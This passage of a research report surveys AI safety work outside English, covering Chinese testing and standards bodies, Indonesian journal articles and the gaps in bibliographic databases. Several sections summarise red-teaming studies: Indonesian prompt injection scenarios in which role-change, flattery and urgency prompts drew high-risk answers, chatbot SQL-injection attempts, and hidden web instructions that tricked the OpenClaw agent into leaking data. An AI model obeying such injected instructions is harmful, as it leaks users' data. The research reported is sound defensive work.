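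The tests have since moved closer to what AI safety researchers study elsewhere. Concordia reported in AI Safety in China that CAICT widened its benchmark in February 2026 to cover frontier risks. According to ChinAI, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models for its 2026 evaluations and planned to test them in June and July, then issue certificates and publish the results. Because registration is voluntary, companies that expect bad results can stay out, so the published scores may make Chinese models look safer than they are on average.

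### The ranking of loss of control

A state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, has published a report that ranks AI risks by priority for governance. The think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of artificial general intelligence but gave this risk medium-to-low priority, considering it unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia's summary in AI Safety in China. The think tank also tested models that write code and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

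The ranking is about what a government should deal with first, so the authors could consider loss of control disastrous and still put it low on the list if they thought it was far off. Many alignment researchers would disagree that a risk can wait because it is unlikely to arise soon. They think the necessary research may take longer than the warning period, so work has to start while the danger still looks remote. Concordia's summary doesn't indicate that the think tank had new evidence about how likely loss of control is. The report would therefore change little in technical research, but it could correct a policy analyst's assumption that Chinese institutes either ignored the risk or treated it as urgent.

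One think tank's ranking also soon becomes a poor guide to official views. In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai about improving safeguards against loss of control, and Cognitive Revolution compares his speech favourably with those of American politicians. In September Concordia led an issue of *AI Safety in China* with the news that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology. The *Qiushi* article followed in November. Lee cautions that the Chinese specialists who work on frontier risk appear to have much less authority than the security services and the industrial ministries. Official attention to loss of control has grown, but the risk does not necessarily rank above political security or economic growth.

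Concordia runs its own tests and publishes the results in both Chinese and English. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform plots the capability of 47 models against their safety in five areas, including cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety scores for loss of control had stagnated. These results are more relevant than a priority ranking to whether AI is getting harder to control.

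### Standards, official warnings and unpublished tests

The standards committee TC260 has set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. Its vice-chairs include Wei Kai of CAICT and people from police and cybersecurity bodies. At the group's first meeting, on March 31, 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising one another's test results. According to AI Safety in China, the priorities TC260 published a few days later include agent safety, safety guardrails, data security and services in which AI imitates a person. The same people therefore help write research papers, run tests and draft standards, so a reader who follows only the papers sees just part of their work.

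The standards and related reports deal more with products already in use than with speculative dangers. Concordia writes in AI Safety in China that TC260 has published a 90-page report on AI agent safety, which maps 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. It also says that earlier guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. Such documents may contain ideas for managing agents that would interest engineers anywhere, but as grey literature they are easy to miss.

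Some official writing is hard to recognise as AI safety even in Chinese. In March 2026 the country's cybersecurity emergency team warned about OpenClaw, an AI agent that many people in China were installing. Hidden instructions on web pages could trick it into leaking data, and it could misunderstand what its user wanted. A week later the Ministry of State Security issued guidance titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a joke about the agent's lobster emblem. The phrase drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, according to AI Safety in China. The title contains 安全 ("safety") but doesn't mention AI, so a keyword search for 人工智能安全 ("AI safety") could miss the document.

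University think tanks also publish on this subject. For the 2026 World AI Conference, Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University wrote a Chinese-language report on trends in global AI governance, which Fudan published itself. Other documents reach English readers through joint work. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, an international organisation, released two standards for testing the security of generative AI and language models. People from Chinese and Western companies and universities wrote or reviewed them, but employees of the Chinese company Ant Group did most of the writing for the language model standard, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*. Readers might not think of that standard as Chinese work.

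Many safety tests by Chinese companies are not available in any language. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those results were public at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models. Cognitive Revolution reports that five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations. The two findings are compatible because the second counts any company that publishes results, even if it does so for only one of dozens of models.

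Companies may have tested many of the other models privately. Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly evaluates its models for frontier risks without releasing the results. Better translation and indexing cannot make unpublished results available. Chinese companies publish little about how they manage frontier risks. Labenz's best guess is that they and the government both regard setting standards as the government's job.

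## What Indonesian and other regional journals publish on AI safety

Chinese researchers mostly seem to write up their safety experiments in English. Indonesian academics have stronger reasons to publish in their own country's journals, which have multiplied over the past decade. Indonesia is therefore a good place to look for safety research that the field might miss. The articles found so far include a few small, original tests of chatbots in Indonesian, but much of the rest applies familiar ideas to Indonesian law and society.

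### The growth of Indonesian-language publishing

In 1990 the Dimensions database contained almost nothing in Indonesian. By 2023 Indonesian accounted for 2.69% of its articles and conference papers, according to Pradier and colleagues. That is roughly 157,000 papers, compared with almost 5 million in English. French, the second-largest language of science in 1990, had fallen to 1.05%. Only Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish grew faster than English over the period.

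Pradier and colleagues give two main reasons for the Indonesian growth. First, a 2014 government decree required the country's universities to make all their scientific publications openly available. Second, Indonesian institutions adopted Open Journal Systems on a huge scale. This free software runs a journal online, from submission to publication, so a university department can start one without a commercial publisher. Indonesia now publishes more open-access journals than any other country.

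Both explanations fit the timing, but nobody has shown how much of the growth came from each, or from better indexing. Many journals still cannot afford DOIs, and OpenAlex labels some Indonesian papers as English, so the true share may be higher than 2.69%. The figure also leaves out English-language articles in Indonesian journals, such as Anakotta's on superintelligence and terrorism.

Career rules give Indonesian academics another reason to publish at home. Lecturers earn credit towards promotion for articles in accredited national journals, and more credit if the journal has a higher grade. SINTA, a government index of journals and researchers, grades these journals from 1, the highest, to 6. A full professorship has usually also required a paper in a respected international journal, but a lecturer can advance a long way without one. Readers can search for Indonesian articles on Garuda,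 a national portal.

These journals cover technical subjects as well as law and the humanities. Pradier and colleagues found that Indonesian journals had built strong national readerships in every field, including engineering and the natural sciences, where English dominates elsewhere. Indonesian-language computing journals could therefore contain both safety experiments and commentary.

### Looking for AI safety in Indonesian

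Indonesian has separate words for the two ideas that Chinese combines in 安全. *Keselamatan* usually means safety, as in road safety, and *keamanan* usually means security. Indonesian authors use *keamanan* for the security of computers, nations and people's lives in general, so a search for *keamanan kecerdasan buatan* ("AI security") returns articles with little in common. Other useful search terms are *keselamatan AI* ("AI safety"), *penyelarasan AI* ("AI alignment") and *etika kecerdasan buatan* ("AI ethics"). Many Indonesian journals also publish in English, so a thorough search needs both languages.

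Five general web searches in Indonesian found the eight journal articles described below. Nobody searched Garuda or SINTA for this report, and web search engines favour articles with open full text and descriptive titles, so these articles show what kinds of work exist, but not how much there is or which kind is most common.

### Tests of chatbots in Indonesian

The most detailed experiment appeared in English in *Sinkron*, an Indonesian computing journal. In *Security Evaluation of Indonesian LLMs for Digital Business Using STAR Prompt Injection*, Irwandi, Silitonga and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions meant to make a language model break its rules. They drafted 50 scenarios in Indonesian with help from a generative model, then edited and checked them by hand. The scenarios were set in areas such as financial services and customer support.

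The team put the scenarios to three commercial models and scored each answer from 0 to 2 on five measures:

- how much technical detail it leaked
- how easily someone could misuse it
- how weakly the model refused
- how much internal reasoning it disclosed
- how far the model gave in to emotional pressure

The total ran from 0 to 10. A score of 0 to 3 counted as low risk, 4 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

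| Model | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (a lightweight GPT-4-class version) | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12% | 76% | 12% |

Gemini gave its six high-risk answers after prompts that directly asked it to take on a different role, or that used flattery, complaints, urgency or appeals against censorship. Irwandi and colleagues conclude that defences against explicit attacks work fairly well, but emotional and contextual manipulation remains a problem.

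The team did not run the same scenarios in English, so the experiment does not show that the models are less safe in Indonesian. It also tested the models through their public interfaces, without connecting them to any company's confidential system. A model that described how businesses usually handle an account problem could therefore score as leaking technical detail even if it revealed nothing secret. The article does not report that two people scored the answers independently, and it was published only a month after submission. But the team posted all the scenarios online, so other researchers could translate them into English and compare the two languages using newer models.

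Wiyono, Anjaini and Rosyidi (2026) tested four chatbots (AlexAI, Gemini, Claude and Dola) in *Analisis Kerentanan Keamanan Chatbot Berbasis Large Language Model Terhadap Serangan SQL Injection*, an article in Indonesian with an English abstract. SQL injection is an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form in the hope that the website will run them. The study focuses mainly on a newer version, in which an attacker gets a chatbot to write a harmful database command that another part of the system then runs.

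The researchers gave each chatbot the same ten kinds of challenge, including attempts to override its instructions and extract a database's structure. They also scanned AlexAI's web application with standard security tools. None of the attacks succeeded, although the scans found some weaknesses in how the web application was set up. The researchers conclude that a chatbot's security depends on the surrounding software as well as on the model.

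The failed attacks are weak evidence that the chatbots are secure. Wiyono and colleagues worked as ordinary users and acknowledge that they could judge only the behaviour visible from outside. They could not see whether a chatbot had a database, or whether it ever turned a user's words into database commands. A chatbot with no database would pass this part of the test however poor its defences were.

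A third test examined whether language models understand Indonesian hate speech expressed through sarcasm, euphemism or local metaphor. Azida, Marwa and colleagues at Universitas Gadjah Mada in Yogyakarta published it in June 2026 as *Bias Algoritma dan Kegagalan Pragmatik AI dalam Mengidentifikasi Ujaran Kebencian Berbasis Budaya*. They collected social media posts, analysed their meaning and then gave them to Claude. Claude recognised the posts as implicit criticism and understood the function of the emoticons. But it treated two metaphors, *daun nangka* ("jackfruit leaf") and *daun sawit* ("oil palm leaf"), as merely absurd humour and missed their local meaning.

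Researchers who test models only in English could not find this kind of failure, but an Indonesian reader may spot it at once. The evidence covers only two metaphors and one AI system, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. Azida and colleagues also found political satire in all of their material, so a moderation system that got better at catching such posts might remove more hate speech but also legitimate criticism of politicians.

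Two other studies relate only partly to AI safety. Prayoga, Ermawan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Machine Translation Models and LLMs for Indonesian–Javanese Translation Across Speech Levels*, tested how well AI handles Javanese, in which speakers choose different words depending on the respect they owe the listener. They measured language ability rather than safety, but a safety test in Javanese would need a model that can handle these speech levels. Four of the five authors gave student email addresses. Tjiptabudi, Ndaumanu and Setiawati (2026), in *Generative AI-based website security testing*, examined educational websites in Indonesia and argue that schools and universities have deployed AI faster than anyone has assessed its security, even though Indonesia counts education as strategic information infrastructure.

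### Legal commentary and reviews

Much of the legal writing is about whether existing Indonesian law can deal with AI. Putra and Putri (2025), in *Regulasi Kecerdasan Buatan (AI) dalam Perspektif Hukum Indonesia*, used what Indonesian lawyers call the normative method. They read the statutes, looked for gaps and compared the result with a foreign model, the European Union's AI Act. They found that Indonesia has no law specifically on AI. The main law on electronic transactions recognises only an "electronic agent", a device that acts automatically on electronic information. Putra and Putri consider this definition too narrow for systems that produce new content and decisions.

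Putra and Putri also examine who would be liable for harm. Under the civil code, an AI system's owner or operator can be liable much as an employer is for an employee. They doubt this rule works when a system does something its makers could not predict or control. The government was preparing two presidential regulations, on an AI roadmap and AI ethics, but neither would include penalties, and Putra and Putri fear the regulations would be a "paper tiger". They recommend a law that sorts AI systems by risk, an independent supervisor and a national consortium to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI.

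A policy researcher outside Indonesia would recognise most of these proposals from the European debate. The article is more useful for its account of how Indonesian institutions have responded to AI. In 2023 the financial regulator and an industry association issued a code of ethics for AI in financial technology, with no firm sanctions. In early 2025 the Constitutional Court banned the use of AI to manipulate pictures of candidates in election campaigns. Someone surveying election rules around the world could easily overlook that decision.

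In *Kecerdasan Buatan dan Keamanan Manusia*, Al-Husin (2025) discusses AI in security and defence from the viewpoint of international relations, weighing more effective military operations against the risks of automation. "Human security" (*keamanan manusia*) is an established term for protecting people rather than states, so it has little to do with what AI researchers mean by AI safety or computer security.

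Literature reviews can bring local research to a wider audience, but only if they include it. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Identification*, Syukrina and Nugraha (2025) aimed to classify the risks of AI and trace their causes. They work at Universitas Indonesia and published the review in English in the university's engineering journal. They searched Scopus and the IEEE's engineering library, and chose 40 articles from the 2,876 records returned. They accepted only open-access journal articles in English from 2020 to 2024, and excluded those that were highly technical or covered a single sector.

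These rules excluded everything in Indonesian. At least one of the 40 articles came from an Indonesian journal that publishes in English. Syukrina and Nugraha illustrate their findings with three incidents, none of them Indonesian: an Australian television network's altered picture of a politician, a fatal Tesla crash in the United States and dangerous advice from the chatbot service Nomi. They sort the risks into technological, social and regulatory, and discuss familiar problems such as bias, privacy and unclear accountability. A reader of the international literature would learn little about Indonesia from the review. Its account of the selection also contains an error. Rejecting 2,600 of 2,697 studies should leave 97, but Syukrina and Nugraha report 119.

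Together with three articles in Indonesian journals mentioned earlier, by Anakotta, Peters, and Prathama and colleagues, the eight fall into these groups:

| Kind of work | In Indonesian | In English |
|---|---|---|
| Law, ethics and policy commentary | Putra and Putri; Al-Husin | Anakotta; Peters |
| Literature review | | Syukrina and Nugraha |
| Original test or experiment | Azida and colleagues; Wiyono and colleagues | Irwandi and colleagues; Tjiptabudi and colleagues; Prayoga and colleagues; Prathama and colleagues |

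Six of the 11 articles are original tests, four are commentary and one is a review. The wider literature may look quite different, since most of the other articles from the same searches were legal or philosophical essays and general reviews of AI's effects. None of the six tests deals with loss of control, deceptive models or other dangers from highly capable AI. Those subjects appear only in the commentary, where Anakotta and Peters discuss superintelligence. Seven of the 11 articles are in English, so they don't need translating.

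### Local evidence

Regional research could add evidence that English-language papers tend to lack about how models fail in local languages and about incidents in local institutions. The tests above provide a little evidence of such model failures. But the fullest evidence on Indonesian may already be in another team's English paper on arXiv, where many Chinese groups also post in English. Irwandi and colleagues credit that team with the first safety test set designed around Indonesian culture. The set covers Indonesian and regional languages and revealed significant gaps in existing models.

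The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes an exercise it ran with partner institutes across nine Asia-Pacific countries. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The organisers developed a method for testing language models in different languages and cultures. They found that cultural bias was not uncommon even in everyday use, and that a single prompt was often enough to produce it.

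*Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages*, a report in the trade magazine Campaign Asia, adds that 86.1% of the incidents needed only one prompt. The figure in the title does not necessarily mean that models are more biased in regional languages. If testers wrote most of their prompts in those languages, most of the incidents would occur in them too. A fair comparison needs the number of incidents per prompt in each language. Still, the exercise was much broader than any of the Indonesian articles, and because the report is in English, a safety researcher could use it without a translator.

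University repositories contain some relevant student work that never appeared in a journal. In Indonesia, Anwar built an open-source language model from 400 Indonesian court rulings on human trafficking, because general-purpose models write fluently about law but risk inventing facts and departing from Indonesian case law. Lawyers elsewhere have the same problem, but a test using only American or European cases could not measure how serious it is in Indonesian courts.

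Local incidents are harder to use as evidence because the accounts often lack detail. Putra and Putri report that Indonesian police uncovered fake material in which the then finance minister seemed to promise people gifts, but they give no date, number of victims or police document. They also say that the government has begun to use facial recognition for public surveillance without clear duties to audit it, but they do not examine a particular system.

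*Safeguarding Indonesia's Digital Future with Culturally-Aware AI Red Teaming*, a newsletter article from AI Safety Indonesia, reports a data leak from an Indonesian financial institution's chatbot. A researcher would need to confirm the leak with the institution or a regulator before counting it as a documented case. If the account is genuine, it would be useful to anyone who collects AI incidents, because the databases researchers usually consult depend heavily on English-language news.

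### Malaysia, Estonia and Latin America

A journal of Universiti Teknologi MARA (UiTM) in Malaysia has published one of the few attempts to measure AI safety research worldwide, by researchers at two other Malaysian universities. *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) analysed 608 Scopus documents, found by searching titles, abstracts and keywords for "AI safety" or "safe AI" in June 2025. More than 80% of the documents dated from 2021 or later, and just over half were conference papers.

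Authors in the United States contributed to 37% of the documents, those in the United Kingdom to 19%, Germany 9%, China 8% and India 4%. African countries accounted for about 2% and Latin America for about 1%. Azmi and colleagues conclude that a few countries shape the debate, and call for more multilingual and non-Western research. They also found that computer scientists worked with ethicists or lawyers on fewer than 7% of the co-authored papers.

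Their figures show who uses two English phrases in journals and conferences that Scopus covers, not who does safety research. The search would miss a paper on "value alignment" that never mentioned "AI safety", and a Chinese paper that translated 安全 as "security". It also brought in some irrelevant work. The 20 most cited documents include a review of battery monitoring for electric aircraft but not *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an arXiv preprint. The most cited document, a 2021 proposal for independent audits of AI, had 104 citations.

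The sample may also favour well-known work. Azmi and colleagues describe the 608 documents in one place as the "most cited publications", but elsewhere they seem to treat them as the complete set of results. If they did select by citations, papers from regional journals were less likely to be included, and the geographic gap would look wider than it is. The paper also gives two citation totals, 6,071 in the text and 3,971 in the table. Only the lower figure matches the reported average of 6.53 per document.

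Azmi and colleagues call Southeast Asia's contribution negligible, but their own table lists 17 documents from Singapore, more than from Italy or Japan. Indonesia is not among the top 20 countries. The count could not have included the Indonesian tests described above, which were all published after the search.

Work on alignment also appears in much smaller languages, such as Estonian. *Superintellekti väärtuste joondamise probleem* ("The superintelligence value alignment problem"), a bachelor's thesis in philosophy from the University of Tartu in Estonia, argues that a superintelligence's values and people's values need to be compatible because such a system might be hostile or indifferent to humans. The argument is familiar, and a bachelor's thesis would rarely change a field's conclusions, but its catalogue record shows how a small error can hide a work. The record has an English title,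 but its English subject term is "artificial intellect", so a search of the subject field for "artificial intelligence" would miss it.

Latin America is the largest gap in these searches and the Malaysian study. Its journals developed alongside shared regional services, including the index Latindex, which began in 1995, and SciELO, an online library of open-access journals that followed in 1998. Pradier and colleagues consider Latin America the only region to have built a system of research publishing that is relatively independent of English. The Malaysian study counts a Spanish or Portuguese article only if Scopus covers the journal and the record contains one of the two English phrases. The 1% figure is therefore a very poor measure of how much Latin American researchers write on AI safety. A better measure would require searching SciELO in Spanish and Portuguese. India, Japan, South Korea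 and Russia would each need a search of their own journals too.

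## What the scholarly databases leave out

Any count of worldwide AI safety research includes only what its databases contain, as the Malaysian study's 1% figure for Latin America shows. The free databases hold very little of what Chinese-language journals have published since the mid-2010s, when most AI safety research has appeared.

### Counts of "global" safety research

Probably the largest counts of AI safety research come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018 to 2023. Both omit articles published only in Chinese. Their figures come from ETO's online dashboard, the Research Almanac, which according to its *Documentation* excludes every article that has neither an English title nor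 an English abstract. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* announced data through 2024 but still describes the dashboard as covering English-language research.

ETO adopted this rule because it lacked Chinese data. The Almanac draws on a private collection of more than 280 million articles that ETO assembles from arXiv, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, Papers with Code and The Lens. Earlier versions covered Chinese journals better, but ETO says Chinese policies now prevent it and many other organisations outside China from accessing those sources. ETO also considers it too expensive to translate every title and abstract in the collection. It warns users to interpret its figures on China with particular care.

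A statistical model then picks out the articles on AI safety. ETO's staff trained it on 2,806 articles that they had marked as relevant or not, using a broad definition that includes robustness, unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment. When other researchers independently marked 256 of the articles, they agreed with the staff 75% of the time. In a test on articles that people had labelled, 73.1% of the model's picks were relevant, and it found 79.8% of the relevant articles. At those rates, if the model picks 1,000 articles, about 731 are relevant and it misses about 185 others, so the true total is about 916. The model's count is close to that total because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out, but no opposite error offsets the articles lost when a Chinese journal is missing from the data.

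The missing articles could change the ranking of countries. Of the roughly 45,000 articles in the 2018–2023 count, 30% had authors at American organisations and 12% had authors at Chinese ones, a difference of about 8,100 articles. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of about 997,300 articles in Chinese-language science journals in 2023. Assuming the same output in each of the six years, the gap would close if one in 740 of those journals' articles met ETO's broad definition and was missing from its data, but nobody knows the real share.

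Before ETO, researchers mapped the field with subscription databases. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for papers from 1985 to 2019. They wrote English queries on topics such as "reward hacking" and "AI policy", and adjusted them on Scopus until about 90% of the results were relevant. This removed irrelevant papers but could not reveal relevant ones that the queries missed. They found rapid growth after 2015, driven mainly by work on interpretability, and "a severe lack" of concrete policy proposals, but Chinese-language policy reports had little chance of appearing in their searches. Juric and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of queries could distort the counts and that much safety work never reaches peer-reviewed venues, but did not list language among the limitations.

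| Count | Where the records come from | When a Chinese-language journal article would count |
|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Scopus, Web of Science, Google Scholar | If a database holds it and the record matches an English query |
| ETO | Five merged sources, including OpenAlex | If a source holds it with an English title or abstract, and the model picks it |
| Azmi and colleagues | Scopus | If Scopus holds it and the record contains "AI safety" or "safe AI" |
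| Concordia AI | Its own collection of papers by Chinese authors | If Concordia finds it and it concerns frontier AI |

### The rise and fall of Chinese papers in OpenAlex

The loss of Chinese articles is easiest to trace in OpenAlex, because anyone can download the whole database. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) examined a copy from June 30, 2024. They compared ten leading research countries using almost 43 million articles, preprints and conference papers from 2000 to 2023 that OpenAlex labelled as English.

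In OpenAlex, China's annual publication total rose steeply from 2000, reached the American level by 2011 and then fell to a low in 2016. None of the other nine countries had a swing like this. The swing came from journal articles, not preprints or conference papers. Chinese output grew steadily throughout in Web of Science and Scopus, so the fall in OpenAlex did not reflect a real decline in research. From 2016 onwards, the three databases gave almost the same totals for China.

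Zheng and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that OpenAlex had mistakenly placed foreign institutions in China, which would have inflated the Chinese total around 2011. They found 301 institutions listed as Chinese that had papers from 2011 but none from 2016. They checked the 50 with the most papers, and all were in China.

The other explanation was that OpenAlex's sources had changed. Zheng and colleagues found 4,506 journals with papers from 2011 but none from 2016. These journals accounted for about 41% of China's 2011 papers, and 92% of their papers had come from CNKI, the Chinese journal database. Among journals that appeared in both years, the 50 with the steepest falls went from 55,536 papers to 114, and OpenAlex had taken the articles of 49 of them from CNKI.

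CNKI supplied about 60% to 70% of China's records in OpenAlex for each year from 2003 to 2011. Its share fell to 34.7% for 2014 and 1.6% for 2016. When Zheng and colleagues removed all CNKI records, the strange rise and fall disappeared. Even when CNKI's share was high, OpenAlex included only part of what CNKI held. Its coverage of CNKI articles from Tsinghua and Peking universities was low and erratic.

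Why the supply ended is less clear. Zheng and colleagues suspect that CNKI tightened access for overseas users, which may have blocked automated collection by OpenAlex or its predecessor, Microsoft Academic Graph. They call their evidence circumstantial because they could not inspect either side's systems. The closure of Microsoft Academic Graph in 2021 probably matters more. Zhang and colleagues found that over 94% of the Chinese journal articles in OpenAlex were already in Microsoft Academic Graph. CNKI's suspension of foreign access in 2023 therefore came too late to explain the fall.

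The timing is especially bad for AI safety research, because most of the documents in the Malaysian study date from 2021 or later, after CNKI records had almost vanished from OpenAlex. Someone who used OpenAlex to chart Chinese-language safety research over time might conclude that there was hardly any, when the database had stopped receiving most Chinese journal articles.

### What an English abstract reveals and hides

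Zheng and colleagues selected only papers labelled as English, but most of China's records for 2003 to 2011 came from CNKI, a database of mainly Chinese-language journals. To find out why, they checked the full texts of 100 of these CNKI papers from each of seven years between 2000 and 2016, and 99% were in Chinese.

At the time, OpenAlex guessed a work's language from its abstract, or from its title if it had no abstract, without examining the full text. Many Chinese journals print an English title and abstract above a Chinese article, so OpenAlex could identify the abstract's language correctly and still label the article as English.

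Mislabeling a paper's language can affect articles like the review of language model risks by Jiang and colleagues, which is in Chinese with an English abstract. The abstract lets people find it by searching in English. But if a database labels the review as English, readers who limit their results to English will discover that the text is in Chinese only when they open it, and readers who limit their results to Chinese will miss it. Anyone who counts papers by language will add it to the English total.

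OpenAlex also keeps a title in only one language for each work, according to Zhang and colleagues. A title search for 价值对齐 ("value alignment") will therefore miss any article stored under its English title, and a search for the English phrase will miss any stored under its Chinese one. A careful search needs both languages, even for articles that have titles in both.

In *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues tested the database's language labels on a sample of 6,836 articles from 2000 to 2020. Fourteen people checked the full texts, or reliable catalogue records where they could not get the text. They could determine the language of 5,747 articles, and found that 14.7% of OpenAlex's labels were wrong. Most of the errors were articles in other languages labelled as English. About 3% of the articles labelled as English were in Chinese, which amounts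 to an estimated 5.5 million articles because OpenAlex labels so many as English. An estimated 4 million more were in Russian and 3.6 million in Korean.

| Source | Share of articles in English, 2000–2020 |
|---|---|
| Web of Science | 96.4% |
| OpenAlex, by its own labels | 75% |
| OpenAlex, after correction | 68% |

OpenAlex contained more work in other languages than its language labels indicated. After correcting for labelling errors, Céspedes and colleagues estimated that it had nearly twice as many Chinese articles and almost three times as many Russian ones as the labels showed. The Chinese labels were the least reliable of those for the 11 main languages, and only 63.7% of the articles labelled as Chinese were in Chinese.

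OpenAlex labelled few Chinese-language articles as Chinese. Zhang and colleagues examined about 1.5 million OpenAlex articles from leading Chinese-language journals and found that 92% were labelled as English and only 5%, about 77,000, as Chinese. A reader who filtered for Chinese would have missed nearly all of these articles. A few months earlier, Zheng and colleagues had found only 5,140 publications from 2000 to 2023 that OpenAlex labelled as Chinese, of which only 46 came from CNKI. This cannot be the total for the whole database. They may have counted only works for which OpenAlex had identified an institution in China, and many records for Chinese journals lack one.

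Zheng and colleagues also checked 200 papers labelled as English from each of Indonesia, France and South Korea, in each of five years between 2000 and 2023. A relatively high share of the papers from Indonesia were in another language, but few of those from France and South Korea were. This mislabelling hides part of the growth in Indonesian-language publishing. It would affect articles such as the chatbot study by Wiyono and colleagues, which is in Indonesian with an English abstract.

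The South Korean result seems to conflict with the estimate of 3.6 million mislabelled Korean articles. But Zheng and colleagues sampled only papers for which OpenAlex had identified a South Korean institution. OpenAlex may identify institutions less often for articles in Korean, in which case the sample would have missed many of them.

### How much of China's journals OpenAlex holds

Zhang and colleagues checked how well OpenAlex covers the 1,987 Chinese-language journals that Peking University Library lists as the country's core journals. They compared OpenAlex's records from November 2024 with those of Wanfang Data, a Chinese commercial database. One of the team works for Wanfang, which gave them access to its complete records. OpenAlex held only 734 of the journals (37%) and about 24% of the articles in those 734.

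| Subject | Journals in OpenAlex | Articles from those journals in OpenAlex |
|---|---|---|
| Biological sciences | 70% | 31% |
| Medicine and health | 64% | 19% |
| Industrial technology | 34% | 27% |
| Philosophy and religion | 19% | 34% |
| Politics and law | 15% | 18% |
| All core journals | 37% | 24% |

Chinese libraries file computing under industrial technology, so that row is the closest match for technical safety research. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all articles that OpenAlex has, if the missing journals publish about as many articles as the ones it includes. That share is roughly 9% in industrial technology and about 3% in politics and law. These figures are averages across all years, and coverage of recent years is lower. A reader who relied on OpenAlex would be unlikely to find many of the journal articles by the legal scholars who drafted China's model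 AI laws.

Part of the problem is how China registers DOIs, which databases use to match records. About 72% of the articles that Zhang and colleagues could match had a DOI in Wanfang, but OpenAlex had DOIs for only 27% of its Chinese articles. The two agencies that register DOIs for Chinese-language journals collect less information than Crossref, the main international agency, and do not offer it for bulk download. OpenAlex must collect details from web pages instead, and its software often misses them. OpenAlex had the right number of authors for only 40% of the matched articles, and for many it recorded only the first author. Only 7% of its records of Chinese articles included any references, so its counts miss most citations in Chinese journals.

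ETO's language rule may exclude fewer Chinese articles than its wording suggests. Nearly 90% of the matched articles had English titles, which are enough to satisfy the rule. The share is probably lower among articles that OpenAlex lacks, because OpenAlex took many of its records from CNKI's English site. Still, most of the missing Chinese articles probably never reach ETO's sources. If so, dropping the language rule would add little to ETO's counts unless ETO also found a new source of Chinese records.

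### Access to CNKI from abroad

CNKI says it holds 1,979 of the 1,987 core journals, so a foreign researcher could avoid most of these gaps by searching it directly. But China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation of CNKI in May 2022, and the copyright problems that followed limited access to some journals, according to the Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023). South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily* reports that the internet regulator also began investigating CNKI in June 2022, over "sensitive information" about major projects and core technologies.

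On April 1, 2023, CNKI suspended foreign downloads of theses, conference papers, patents and statistics. Kyoto University Library (2023) told users that the legal basis was a set of Chinese rules on sending data abroad, in force since September 2022. The main journal database stayed open, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. For AI safety, the suspension therefore mainly affected student theses and conference papers.

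The librarians' joint statement also objected to CNKI deleting the index entries of articles it had removed, because researchers could no longer learn that those articles existed. With an index entry, a reader who cannot download an article can still ask the author or another library for it.

According to the California Digital Library's notice *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), CNKI restored most of the suspended material in March and April 2024, but it had withdrawn some journal articles to check their copyright, and users could not search for or download them. *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), a status chart from CNKI's Western distributor, East View, lists CNKI's citation database as entirely suspended. If it still is, researchers abroad cannot use it to see how often Chinese authors cite a safety paper.

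Ordinary searching is possible again. According to a guide that Japan's National Diet Library updated in September 2026, anyone can search CNKI's overseas site for free but must pay to read the full text. Wanfang's site, with more than 8,800 Chinese journals, is also free to search. A safety researcher in London could therefore look up 大模型安全 ("large model safety/security") and get a list of Chinese articles.

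Databases need to copy records in bulk, so access for individual readers does not solve the problem. ETO's documentation still describes its Chinese sources as inaccessible. A researcher who can search CNKI by hand may therefore know of articles that are missing from every large count of the field.

### Changes to OpenAlex, and the tools that use it

OpenAlex has grown since Zheng and colleagues took their copy in June 2024, but it has not announced any new supply of records from CNKI. *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex* (Priem, 2025) describes a complete rewrite of the database that added 190 million works from university repositories and from DataCite, an agency that registers DOIs for datasets and other research outputs.

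Few of the additions seem to be journal articles. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared copies of OpenAlex from September 2025 and February 2026 for works published from 2018 to 2024. The number of journal articles rose by 1.05%, while repository records increased more than sixfold. But Haupka counted DOIs, which most Chinese articles in OpenAlex lack, so the comparison could have missed new Chinese records. Nobody appears to have repeated Zheng and colleagues' test on the new version.

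OpenAlex's *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) reports that the database has added about 4.6 million records from Japanese repositories, which became available through a single national service. China has no equivalent service in OpenAlex. The nonprofit that runs OpenAlex has also cleaned up the list of journals. One Chinese medical journal, for example, had two entries, one under its Chinese name and one under its English name.

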